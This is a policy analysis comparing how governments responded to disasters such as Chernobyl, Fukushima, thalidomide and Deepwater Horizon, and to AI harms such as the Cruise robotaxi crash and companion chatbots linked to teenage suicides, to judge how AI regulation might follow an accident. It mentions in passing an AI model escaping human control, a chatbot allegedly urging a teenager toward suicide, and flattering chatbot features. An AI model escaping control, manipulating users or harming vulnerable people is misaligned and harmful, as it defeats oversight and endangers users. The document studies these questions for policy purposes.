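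After Chernobyl, governments took five months to agree to warn one another of accidents and eight years to accept outside scrutiny of their own plants. This suggests that how quickly governments agree on a treaty depends more on what it requires than on the disaster that prompted it. Governments have agreed to little more since. In 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed countries to upgrade old reactors, but the parties could not agree on it and in 2015 adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

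The companies and state bodies that ran reactors founded their own organisation, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow on 15 May 1989, and it carried out its first peer review in 1992 at the Paks plant in Hungary, according to WANO. Its members now run more than 460 reactors. WANO copied many of its programmes from INPO, the American industry's inspection body, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. But INPO had the American regulator, the NRC, behind it. No world regulator can close a plant that ignores WANO's advice, so WANO's influence depends on how strict each country's own regulator is.

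### Eight countries after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Governments around the world responded very differently.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity in 2010 | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | About 25% | Shut its oldest reactors within days and passed a law that summer to close the rest by the end of 2022 |
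| Italy | None | Voters rejected plans for new reactors in June 2011 |
| Switzerland | About 40% | The government decided in May 2011 not to replace its five reactors |
| Japan | About 30% | Created a new regulator in September 2012, with new safety standards from July 2013 |
| France | About 75% | Reviewed its reactors and ordered extra backup equipment |
| Britain | About 15% | Reviewed safety, then went ahead with plans for new reactors |
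| United States | About 20% | Approved new reactors in February 2012 and ordered extra safety equipment in March |
| China | About 2% | Stopped approving new reactors from March 2011 to October 2012 |

Some of these responses were weaker than they sound. According to Bellona (2011), an environmental group, the Swiss government hoped to shut the country's five reactors by 2034, but that date assumed each would run for about 50 years. In 2016 Swiss voters rejected fixed closing dates. The following year they approved a ban on new reactors that let the existing ones run as long as they were safe.

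Japan's response was in one way stronger than Germany's, because by May 2012 none of its reactors was running. Japanese reactors had to stop regularly for inspection, and after the accident local leaders were reluctant to let them restart. The government allowed two at the Oi plant to restart in the summer of 2012, but they stopped again in September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years. Under the 2013 standards, a reactor's owner had to satisfy the new regulator before restarting it.

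Japan stopped nearly all of its reactors within fourteen months of the accident, while Germany took twelve years to close its 17 working or repairable reactors. But only Germany had decided to give up nuclear power permanently. Kim (2017) notes that politicians who promised an exit did badly in Japan's general election of December 2012, which the pro-nuclear Liberal Democratic Party won by a landslide. Japanese politicians then debated how to make reactors safe rather than whether to have them. By the end of 2024, utilities had restarted 14 reactors.

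Japan may be the more useful precedent for whether governments would halt AI systems whose safety can't be verified. It kept reactors idle until their owners could show that they met the new standards, even though it had to import expensive fuel to replace the lost power. This was possible because regulators knew how to check whether a reactor could withstand a flood or a loss of power. No regulator has an equally good test for whether an AI model is misaligned, so regulators applying the same rule would have to either keep unverified models off the market indefinitely or accept weaker evidence.

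### Germany's two reversals

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power nine years before Fukushima. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law, in force from April 2002, that banned new reactors and capped the electricity each existing one could produce before it closed. The caps corresponded to an average operating life of 32 years, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a chronology from BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste. Two reactors closed under this law, in November 2003 and May 2005.

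In December 2010 a new coalition, led by Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats, extended the reactors' lives. Dialogue Earth describes mass demonstrations against the extension and a court challenge because the government had not submitted the law to the upper house, which the opposition controlled. The Fukushima accident happened three months after the extension, before the dispute had died down.

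On 14 March 2011, three days into the accident, the German government announced a three-month moratorium. It ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down while inspectors checked every plant. An eighth was already out of service. In Baden-Württemberg's state election on 27 March, the Greens doubled their share of the vote and the Christian Democrats lost a state they had led for almost six decades, according to SEJ's *German Chancellor Angela Merkel Suffers Historic Defeat*. Nearly half of the voters called energy the most important issue, and Winfried Kretschmann became Germany's first Green state premier, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Looking back*.

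An ethics commission appointed by Merkel then advised that Germany could leave nuclear power within a decade. Parliament voted for the exit on 30 June, 111 days after the tsunami, and the law took effect on 6 August. The eight idle reactors never restarted. The last three closed on 15 April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion for investment and production lost because of the rapid exit.

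How much the accident changed depends on the starting point. Take a reactor that opened in 1988, as some of the last three did:

- Under the 2002 law, with a life of 32 years, it would have closed in about 2020.
- The 2010 extension gave newer reactors about 14 more years, so it would have closed in about 2034.
- The 2011 law set the end of 2022 as its last date.

The accident brought the closure forward by about twelve years compared with the 2010 plan, though the reactor still closed slightly later than under the 2002 plan. These dates are approximate because the 2002 law set limits on electricity generated rather than on years of operation. The historian Uekoetter (2012) argues that Fukushima did not end nuclear power in Germany, since the industry had been in decline long before. He is right about the direction of German policy, but without the accident, Merkel's extension might well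 have survived, and a later government could have extended it again.

### Why the responses differed

Differences in reactor danger do not explain why Germany reacted more strongly than other countries. *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games* (Schneider, 2025) reports a comparison of rich countries by nuclear power use per person and exposure to natural disasters. Germany had a low risk on both measures but the most extreme reaction. Japan, which has far more earthquakes and tsunamis, kept nuclear power.

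People may react to the risk they perceive instead. Merkel argued that Fukushima showed even a country as advanced as Japan could not fully control nuclear power, and the accident got far more media coverage in Germany than elsewhere. Fear alone does not determine policy, though. Many Japanese people turned against nuclear power after the accident, but the next government still supported it.

Dependence on nuclear power explains the extreme cases better. Italy could reject new reactors without switching anything off, while France would have had to replace three-quarters of its electricity to give up nuclear power. The accident still affected French politics. The Socialists, who needed the Greens as allies, promised to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to half, and a 2015 law set a 2025 deadline. The government later postponed the target, and parliament dropped it in 2023. Dependence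 explains little about the countries between these extremes. Switzerland relied on reactors more than Japan or the United States did, but still decided not to replace them. Britain and China relied on them much less, but kept building or planning new ones.

A country's alternatives to nuclear power may matter more than the share of its electricity that nuclear power supplies. Germany had plenty of coal, a growing renewable energy industry and power lines to its neighbours. Japan had little fuel of its own and no power lines to other countries. If governments depend on AI for defence or a large part of the economy, and have no substitute, they will probably find it harder to stop using it after an accident. Their dependence may grow each year, which is a reason for concern about waiting for an accident before acting.

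Elections explain much of the timing in Germany. *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) uses surveys from before and after Fukushima. In 2009 and 2010, up to 40% of voters wanted to continue using nuclear power. From March 2011, only about 10% did, about 35% preferred the old phase-out plan, and most of the rest wanted the fastest possible shutdown. Supporters of Merkel's party changed their minds more than any other group.

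Meyer and Schoen argue that the government's change of policy won it no new voters but kept existing ones from leaving. In May 2011, 72% of voters did not find the change credible. About 60% of the Christian Democrats' supporters did, compared with about 12% of the opposition's. They estimate that without the change, the party would have been about 3.9 points away from its own supporters on an 11-point scale of attitudes to nuclear power, assuming voters still saw its position as they had in 2010.

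This is good evidence that the reversal was useful to the government, and weaker evidence that votes were the motive. We can't know how the election would have gone if Merkel had defended her extension. She announced the moratorium 13 days before the Baden-Württemberg vote, so fear of losing could have influenced her, but her party lost the state anyway. The permanent exit came after that defeat, when the government had a clear reason to remove nuclear power as a political issue altogether. Schneider cites a detailed study which found that this was one of the main goals of the decision.

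Parties had something to fear because opponents of nuclear power had been organising since the 1970s. *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* compared 12 democracies over the two years after the accident, using news reports, surveys, parliamentary records and editorials. It suggests that a disaster is more likely to change policy when opponents of the existing policy mobilise intensely. The study was designed to develop hypotheses, so this one still needs to be tested on other cases.

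In *Crisis, Policy Discourse, and Major Policy Change*, Rinscheid (2015) compared Germany with Japan and argued that a decisive factor is the kind of policy community a crisis hits, including how polarised it is. In Germany, critics of nuclear power had research institutes, seats in parliament and experience of government. In Japan, ministries, utilities and the Liberal Democrats had run nuclear policy together for decades, much like what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. In *Why do junctures become critical?*, Rinscheid, Eberlein and colleagues (2020) added Canada to the comparison and emphasised shifts in belief that rival groups share. In Germany, the pro-nuclear side collapsed when leading politicians changed their position almost overnight.

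Polarisation alone is not enough to make a country abandon nuclear power, because the United States had a bitter nuclear debate in 1979 and did not abandon it. Prior policy fits the eight countries' responses better. The three that turned against nuclear power had all restricted it before. Italy had closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum, Switzerland had stopped approving new ones for ten years from 1990, and Germany had passed a phase-out law in 2002. None of the other five had ever adopted a national ban or phase-out. A government that returns to an earlier policy already has a legal model, experts who have worked out the details, and voters who are familiar with it.

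Sweden is a useful check on this pattern. Its voters chose a gradual phase-out in 1980, but in June 2010 its parliament narrowly voted to allow new reactors on existing sites. Like Germany, Sweden had reversed its phase-out less than a year before Fukushima, but it did not return to it afterward. Sweden had held a general election in September 2010 and did not need another until 2014, while Merkel faced important state elections within weeks of the accident. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that having an old policy to return to makes a sharp turn possible, and that whether a government makes the turn depends on political pressure.

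### Thalidomide as a second comparison

Thalidomide offers another comparison of governments that faced the same news. About half of the affected babies were born in West Germany, where a company had developed the drug, so West Germany should have acted first if the amount of harm had decided the response.

| Country | Early measures | Law requiring approval before sale | Time after the drug left the German market |
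|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety review already in force since 1938 | October 1962 | Under 11 months |
| Britain | Voluntary committee from 1964 | October 1968 | Nearly 7 years |
| West Germany | Companies had to report their tests from 1964 | August 1976 | Nearly 15 years |

The three countries acted in almost the reverse order of how much harm they suffered. The United States had the fewest victims but acted first, because it already had an experienced regulator and a bill before Congress.

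Britain had no general law requiring companies to test drugs for safety before selling them. The government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs, under the physician Derrick Dunlop, which began reviewing new drugs in January 1964. The committee had no legal powers, but drug companies promised not to sell anything it had not cleared, and they mostly kept that promise. The Medicines Act of 1968 replaced this system with compulsory licences, which began in 1971. The voluntary system gave Britain some protection years before the law did, though its success may have made the law seem less urgent.

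West Germany had passed its first general drug law in May 1961, six months before the drug's withdrawal. The law required companies to register new medicines but not to prove that they were safe or effective. Parliament amended it in 1964 to require reports of tests, but left most of the responsibility with the companies. Legislators were probably less willing to start again because a comprehensive law had only just come into force.

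Executives of the manufacturer, Grünenthal, went on trial in 1968, and their lawyers disputed the evidence that thalidomide had caused the defects. The court ended the case without a verdict in December 1970, after the company had agreed to pay compensation. Scientists had accepted the link long before then, so the lack of a verdict does not excuse the delay. But the case shows how long a company can dispute the cause of injuries even when their pattern is unusually clear.

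A 1965 European directive also obliged West Germany and the other members of the European Economic Community to require approval before a drug could be sold. West Germany did not fully comply until its law of 1976, which took effect in 1978. An international obligation can therefore take a decade to change what companies must do.

These dates count against explaining the nuclear exit by national character. Schneider mentions writers who attribute the exit partly to a typically German anxiety about technology. If that anxiety were a lasting trait, it should have appeared in the 1960s, after a German drug had injured thousands of German children. Instead, West Germany responded more slowly than Britain or the United States. By 2011 Germany had a Green party and a tested phase-out policy, and the drug debate of 1962 had no equivalent of either.

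### Strict rules and foreign dangers

A national drug law protects the country that passes it, because the harm falls mainly on the people who take the drug. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide protected most American families even while the drug was on sale in Europe. A national ban on reactors gives less protection, because fallout crosses borders. Austria outlawed nuclear power in 1978, but eight years later it was among the western European countries that received the most fallout from Chernobyl. Germany has closed its own reactors, but according to an essay collection in RCC Perspectives, foreign reactors still surround it and supply some of its electricity.

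Suppose ten countries each run a technology with a 1% chance per year of a disaster that would harm all ten. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If one country bans the technology, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^9, or about 8.6%. That country gives up all the technology's benefits at home but still faces about nine-tenths of the danger. If the companies it shuts down move to the other nine countries, its risk may fall even less.

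AI could cause some harms that a national ban would prevent and others that it would not. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice mostly harms its users, so a country can protect its people by banning it. If someone used an AI model to make a pathogen or attack power grids, or if the model escaped human control, countries that had banned the model could suffer as much as the one that built it. A strict law in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, but it would still help if most of the leading developers worked in that country or if other governments copied the law.

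The experience of 1986 suggests that after such a disaster, governments might quickly agree to report serious AI incidents to other countries, since this would be a small burden. A Belgian delegate suggested at the time that the nuclear conventions could be a model for other dangerous industries, according to the IAEA's record of the meeting. Limits on the AI systems themselves would be much harder to agree on, since countries that had just suffered from Chernobyl did not demand such limits on reactors. The Option Space recommends building institutions for international cooperation on AI before a crisis. Even with the IAEA already in place, governments took eight years to produce a treaty on reactor safety.

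## Well-known disasters that brought little binding change

After thalidomide, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, at least some governments adopted binding rules. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the COVID-19 pandemic and the East Palestine derailment of 2023 are stronger examples of disasters that brought little binding change, although in each case governments did more than critics sometimes admit. These cases show where a response can stall, but not how often disasters fail to change the law, because they were chosen as examples of failure.

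### A larger oil spill with a smaller law

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 257,000 barrels of crude oil. Congress had been considering bills on liability for oil spills since the 1970s but could not agree on whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) credits the spill with ending this deadlock. Both houses passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against it, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990, almost 17 months after the accident.

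The act required new tankers to have two hulls, one inside the other, and phased single-hull tankers out of American waters by 2015. A Coast Guard study estimated that a double hull would have reduced the Alaskan spill by more than half, so the rule suited the accident well. The act also made shipowners liable for cleanup and damage up to a limit, or without limit if they had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. A trust fund, financed by a tax on oil, could pay up to $1 billion more per spill.

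On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well into the sea for 87 days. A federal court later put the amount at 3.19 million barrels, more than twelve times the Alaskan spill. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, should have sealed the well in an emergency but failed.

Many members of Congress wanted stricter drilling rules and an end to the 1990 act's $75 million limit on what an offshore operator had to pay in damages. The House approved both on 30 July 2010, by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Most Republicans opposed it, and some Democrats from oil states feared that smaller companies would have to leave the Gulf because nobody would insure them against unlimited liability. Congress did pass the RESTORE Act in 2012, but it mainly sent money from the fines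 to the Gulf states and did not make drilling safer.

The executive branch did more. It suspended deepwater drilling in May 2010. A judge blocked the order in June for lack of justification, and the government issued a new one, which it lifted in October. The administration also broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had collected revenue from drilling while policing its safety. It issued new rules on well design that autumn and a fuller rule on well control, with stricter standards for blowout preventers, in April 2016. The first Trump administration loosened parts of the well-control rule in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some of them again in 2023. In 2012, former members of the presidential commission on the spill gave the Obama administration a B for its response and Congress a D.

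The larger spill produced the weaker law, so size cannot explain the difference. For weeks in 2010, the public could watch live video of oil pouring from the seabed, so images do not explain it either. According to Mowl, Birkland and a co-author attributed the policy changes after the Exxon Valdez spill largely to its powerful images. They also described a contest over blame, in which Exxon pointed first to ice and then to the ship's captain, while campaigners accused the company of letting an incompetent man command a tanker. The 2010 spill also had an obvious company to blame, BP.

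The 1990 act itself is part of the explanation, because a successful law can reduce the demand for another one after the next disaster. The act had already made BP responsible for the cleanup. Under pressure from the White House, BP also agreed to ignore the damages limit and set aside $20 billion for claims, so people who had lost income had less need of a new law to get paid. The Interior Department could also regulate drilling under its existing powers.

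The costs of acting also fell on different people. Shipowners had up to 25 years to replace their tankers, but the drilling moratorium immediately threatened jobs in Louisiana, and politicians there attacked it while oil was still washing ashore.

DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that isolated disasters rarely open a policy window, and that experience has to accumulate. This fits the two spills fairly well. Tankers spilled oil again off California in February 1990 and off Texas that June, while Congress was still working on its bill. No comparable accident followed Deepwater Horizon, and Republicans won the House in November 2010, two months before the presidential commission published its recommendations.

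The new drilling rules after Deepwater Horizon were binding, but an agency's rule is easier to undo than a statute. The Trump administration loosened the well-control rule without a vote in Congress. The double-hull requirement was set by statute, so only Congress could have repealed it.

### A rail-safety bill with two presidents behind it

A Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023. Three days later, crews burned vinyl chloride from five tank cars because officials feared an explosion, and the black cloud appeared in news reports around the world. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2024 that the burn had been unnecessary. Nobody died, but about 2,000 residents had to leave their homes.

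Within a month, senators from both parties introduced the Railway Safety Act. President Biden supported it, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it that May, but the full Senate never voted on it. Senators introduced a third version on 24 February 2026, according to Trains' *Senators introduce new version of Railway Safety Act* (2026). It would require trackside detectors, crews of at least two, and stricter safety standards for a longer list of hazardous materials. One sponsor's office called it "nearly identical" to the 2023 bill, Safety+Health's *Bipartisan Railway Safety Act reintroduced in the Senate* (2026) reports. Supporters had a finished proposal almost from the start, so the lack of one cannot explain why Congress passed nothing.

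The proposal advanced furthest in May 2026, after President Trump endorsed it, when the House transportation committee voted 54 to 11 to insert most of it into a five-year, $580 billion transport bill, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*. Sam Graves, the committee's Republican chairman, voted against the amendment, arguing that it would cost Americans "billions" and objecting particularly to two-person crews. Representative Chris Deluzio, whose Pennsylvania district is close to the derailment site, sponsored the House version. His office's *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His ‘Railway Safety Act’ Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill* (2026) noted that Congress had passed no rail-safety legislation since the accident.

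Supporters of stricter pilot rules succeeded in 2010 by attaching them to a bill that Congress could not easily delay. The same tactic failed with the rail measure because Congress could postpone the transport bill and extend the existing law. In July 2026 Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the committees responsible, was leaning against adding the rail measure to an extension (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). On 2 September Trump signed an extension to 11 December (Jeans-Gail, 2026, *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*). Shortly before that deadline, Land Line reported that the full House had never voted on the transport bill (*Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms*, 2026). Land Line expected another extension, which would leave the decision to the Congress that convenes in January 2027.

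Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so nearly four years after the derailment, supporters would have to start again without some of their allies in Congress. JD Vance, who championed the bill as a senator from Ohio, had become vice president. Troy Nehls, the Republican who proposed the committee amendment, was about to leave the House, as was Graves, the amendment's main opponent on the committee. According to Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to succeed Graves as chairman, wanted to use the 2026 transport bill as a starting point. That could give the rail provisions another chance, but Davis, who works for a transport campaign group, wanted Congress to discard the whole bill.

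The railroads argue that much of the measure has little to do with what went wrong. In FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*, Ian Jefferies, head of their trade association, complains of "extraneous mandates" with no proven safety benefit. He adds that 2025 was the industry's safest year on several measures, with record lows in derailments and employee injuries.

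Jefferies has a point about crew size. The train that derailed had three crew members aboard, so a minimum of two would have changed nothing. The case for better detectors is much stronger. The derailment began with an overheating wheel bearing, which trackside sensors measured at 38°F above the air temperature, then 103°F, and finally 253°F. Norfolk Southern's threshold for stopping a train to inspect a bearing was 170°F, so only the last reading set off an alarm, too late to prevent the derailment. The last two sensors were about 20 miles apart, which a train covers in 24 minutes at 50 miles an hour. Closer sensors or a lower threshold might have caught the fault in time.

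The rail industry's safety record is a reasonable argument against expensive new rules, but it is weaker evidence about rare chemical disasters, because a year with few derailments can still include one in a town with dangerous cargo aboard.

Regulators acted without waiting for Congress, as they had after Deepwater Horizon. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. That June, another agency required railroads to give emergency services prompt information about hazardous cargo. But in September 2026 the NTSB's chair said the FRA had not implemented 95 of the board's recommendations, according to a Chicago Tribune article in the trade magazine Mass Transit. The chair also said the board had unanimously judged 40% of the FRA's responses to these recommendations unacceptable. The FRA said it had returned 44 of the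 95 with comments and was waiting for a reply.

### A pandemic agreement that nobody can sign yet

COVID-19 attracted more attention than any of these accidents. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Congress approved roughly $4.6 trillion for the American response, most of which went to relief rather than to preventing another pandemic.

DeLeo and colleagues argue that the COVID-19 pandemic does not meet the usual definition of a focusing event, because it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts, and its harm was not confined to one area. Their study of the pandemic's first months found that it profoundly affected what Congress and the media discussed, but found no robust lessons yet for similar hazards. This is a reason to be cautious about using COVID-19 to predict the response to a sudden AI accident.

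Governments did adopt new international rules. In June 2024 WHO members amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks, to add a higher level of alert for pandemics. On 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, they adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). Think Global Health describes it as the first international agreement to oblige countries to work towards making medical products in more places.

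But the Pandemic Agreement does not bind anyone yet. Governments left the hardest question to an annex: how countries will share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, drugs and tests that companies develop from them. They can sign the agreement only after they adopt this annex, as PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains. The agreement is therefore still in limbo, and the headline of KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) is wrong to call it signed.

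KBIA describes a dispute broadly between richer and poorer countries. Richer countries want scientists everywhere to have quick and easy access to data on new pathogens. They can point to January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus, which helped companies develop vaccines quickly. But those vaccines went first to rich countries, which bought enough to cover their populations several times over, so poorer countries want a guarantee that if they share a sample, they will get the products that result. Some would restrict the data to users who register and sign a contract with the WHO.

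Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the agreement. A company that made 1 billion doses of a vaccine would supply 200 million, including at least 100 million free. The unfinished annex has to define which manufacturers count as participating.

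Negotiators were supposed to present the annex in May 2026 but missed the deadline. After two more weeks of talks in November, they promised to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Countries would then still have to ratify the agreement. As after Chernobyl, governments agreed more easily on general cooperation than on costly obligations. In 1986, however, they could bring what they had agreed on cooperation into force without settling the costly obligations, whereas the Pandemic Agreement can't take effect until the annex is finished.

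The United States may not be bound even then. It took no part in the final negotiations, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Rebel News reports that the US government also rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations, and that the government says its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026.

### American limits on dangerous pathogen research

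Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In some experiments, scientists make a virus more contagious or deadlier to learn how it might evolve. Reason (2025) points out that fears of a laboratory accident causing a pandemic were once mainstream, and that American restrictions on this research began well before COVID-19.

| Date | Federal measure | What happened next |
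|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Pause in funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS | A review system replaced it in 2017 |
| 2017 | Extra review before the health department funded the riskiest projects | A broader policy followed in 2024 |
| 2024 | Broader review policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025 | President Trump ordered its revision or replacement the day before |
| May 2025 | Executive order to end funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and write a new policy within 120 days | The White House missed the deadline |
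| July 2026 | New policy prohibiting that funding | Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance |

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that universities and other institutions had already prepared for the 2024 policy when Trump intervened. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after his order. Congress had passed a narrower law in December 2022 that barred the health department from funding work on potentially pandemic pathogens in certain foreign countries.

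According to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, earlier systems relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, whereas the 2026 policy considers what an experiment could lead to. The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment (United States Government, 2026). Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. If a project only might have such an outcome, an independent board must review it first. A researcher who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

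This is a real restriction, much stricter on paper than the rules before the pandemic, but it works through funding. Laboratories that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and those that ignore the advice risk only their chances of getting federal money later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require a new statute.

Some scientists think the restrictions already go too far. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that they could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, because gain-of-function research can help scientists develop vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve.

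The disputed origin of COVID-19 may also excuse part of the delay in tightening laboratory rules, but not all of it. The case for strict rules is much stronger if the virus escaped from a laboratory than if it passed to people from animals, because tighter rules would not have prevented a pandemic that began with animals. But a laboratory could cause a future pandemic whatever started this one, and the American government thought the danger serious enough to pause some funding in 2014.

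For AI, the limits of the funding approach matter more than the dispute over the virus. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money privately, so a ban on federal research grants would barely affect them. The 2026 policy also generally allows purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The government promised only to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap.

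## AI harms that have already brought binding rules

There is some evidence from AI itself that harms can lead to binding rules. Since 2023, governments have taken a robotaxi company's driverless cars off the road, restricted chatbots that talk to children, and banned AI tools that undress people in photographs. All of these measures can be enforced against companies, but some of the bills and powers existed before the events that made them famous.

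### A robotaxi company loses its permits

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. The car had not detected her underneath it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

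California already required permits for driverless cars, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could suspend a permit immediately if it found an unreasonable risk to the public. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds: the cars were not safe for public use, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

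The second ground concerned a meeting the day after the crash, at which, according to the DMV, Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped and did not mention the dragging. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had played the complete video several times at the meeting, but the California Highway Patrol, which also attended, backed the DMV's account.

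Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road-safety regulator, although it sent that agency the full video the same day. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 in return for a deferred prosecution.

Cruise's incomplete disclosure probably delayed the suspension, since the DMV spent ten days without the full video, but it also gave the agency a second reason to act. No one can tell whether the dragging alone would have led to a suspension. The accident happened on a public street, where other people could see some of it, but when an AI model misbehaves on its developer's own computers, the developer may hold all the evidence.

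Of these cases, this one comes closest to halting a system because nobody could verify that it was safe. The DMV found that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, and it did not have to prove that they were dangerous in general. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problem before resuming service. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver aboard. Cruise soon stopped its robotaxis nationwide, according to *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns*.

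The crash led California to use its existing powers differently. In August 2023, another state agency had allowed Cruise to run a round-the-clock service, although San Francisco had asked the agency to set safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet before the October crash, IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* reports. The case is good evidence that a permissive government can reverse itself within weeks, but only if there is already a permit it can withdraw.

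### Chatbots and teenage suicides

A companion chatbot is an AI system that holds humanlike conversations and can keep up a relationship with a user over many sessions. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to one. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the chatbot that October. She alleged that the company had used addictive features to draw him in, and that the chatbot had urged him to "come home" seconds before he died.

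In California, state senator Steve Padilla proposed a bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, on 30 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. Garcia testified for it at several hearings, Padilla's office reports. The bill had already reached the state Assembly when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the case. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate approved the final version by 33 to 3 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

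Setzer's death therefore came before the bill and probably helped prompt it. The news of Raine's death came after the bill was introduced and could at most have helped it pass. That news did not make the bill stricter. An early version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)*, would have required regular audits and limited the features that keep users talking. Industry groups opposed that version, and the final law contained neither provision. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which brought back both ideas and replaced SB 243's rules for minors.

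| Subject | Early version of SB 243 | SB 243 as signed in 2025 | Adam's Law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping users talking | Steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and similar features | A reminder to known minors every three hours to take a break | Default limits for children of one hour at a time and two hours a day |
| Audits | Regular audits | None | Independent child-safety audits |
| Suicidal users | A protocol for responding | A published protocol and referrals to crisis services | A protocol for children that also covers imminent threats |

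SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets people sue if a violation injures them and requires companies to send the state annual reports from July 2027 (Loring, 2025, *AI Regulatory Update*). It excludes chatbots used only for customer service and many video game chatbots.

Adam's Law goes further by requiring a company whose companion chatbot is open to children to assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed version, and to document measures that reasonably reduce those risks (National Law Review, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, 2026). People who fear misaligned AI often want a similar rule for frontier models. But the company makes this assessment itself and does not need the state's permission to release the chatbot.

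Raine's death does not fully explain the 2026 law. Newsom signed it with more than ten other bills on children's online safety, after a series of trials over addictive social media, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). One of those bills imposes a four-year ban on toys containing chatbots. Chatbots had become a target of an older campaign that already had organised parents, sympathetic legislators and tested proposals.

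New York passed a companion chatbot law before California did. On 28 October 2026 it adopted a second, which bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" features for users under 18, including flattery and claims to have emotions. From 1 January 2027, the state can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026). AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a New York technology trade group complained of "vague language". The complaint has some merit because the law does not define flattery, and an ordinary polite answer might break it.

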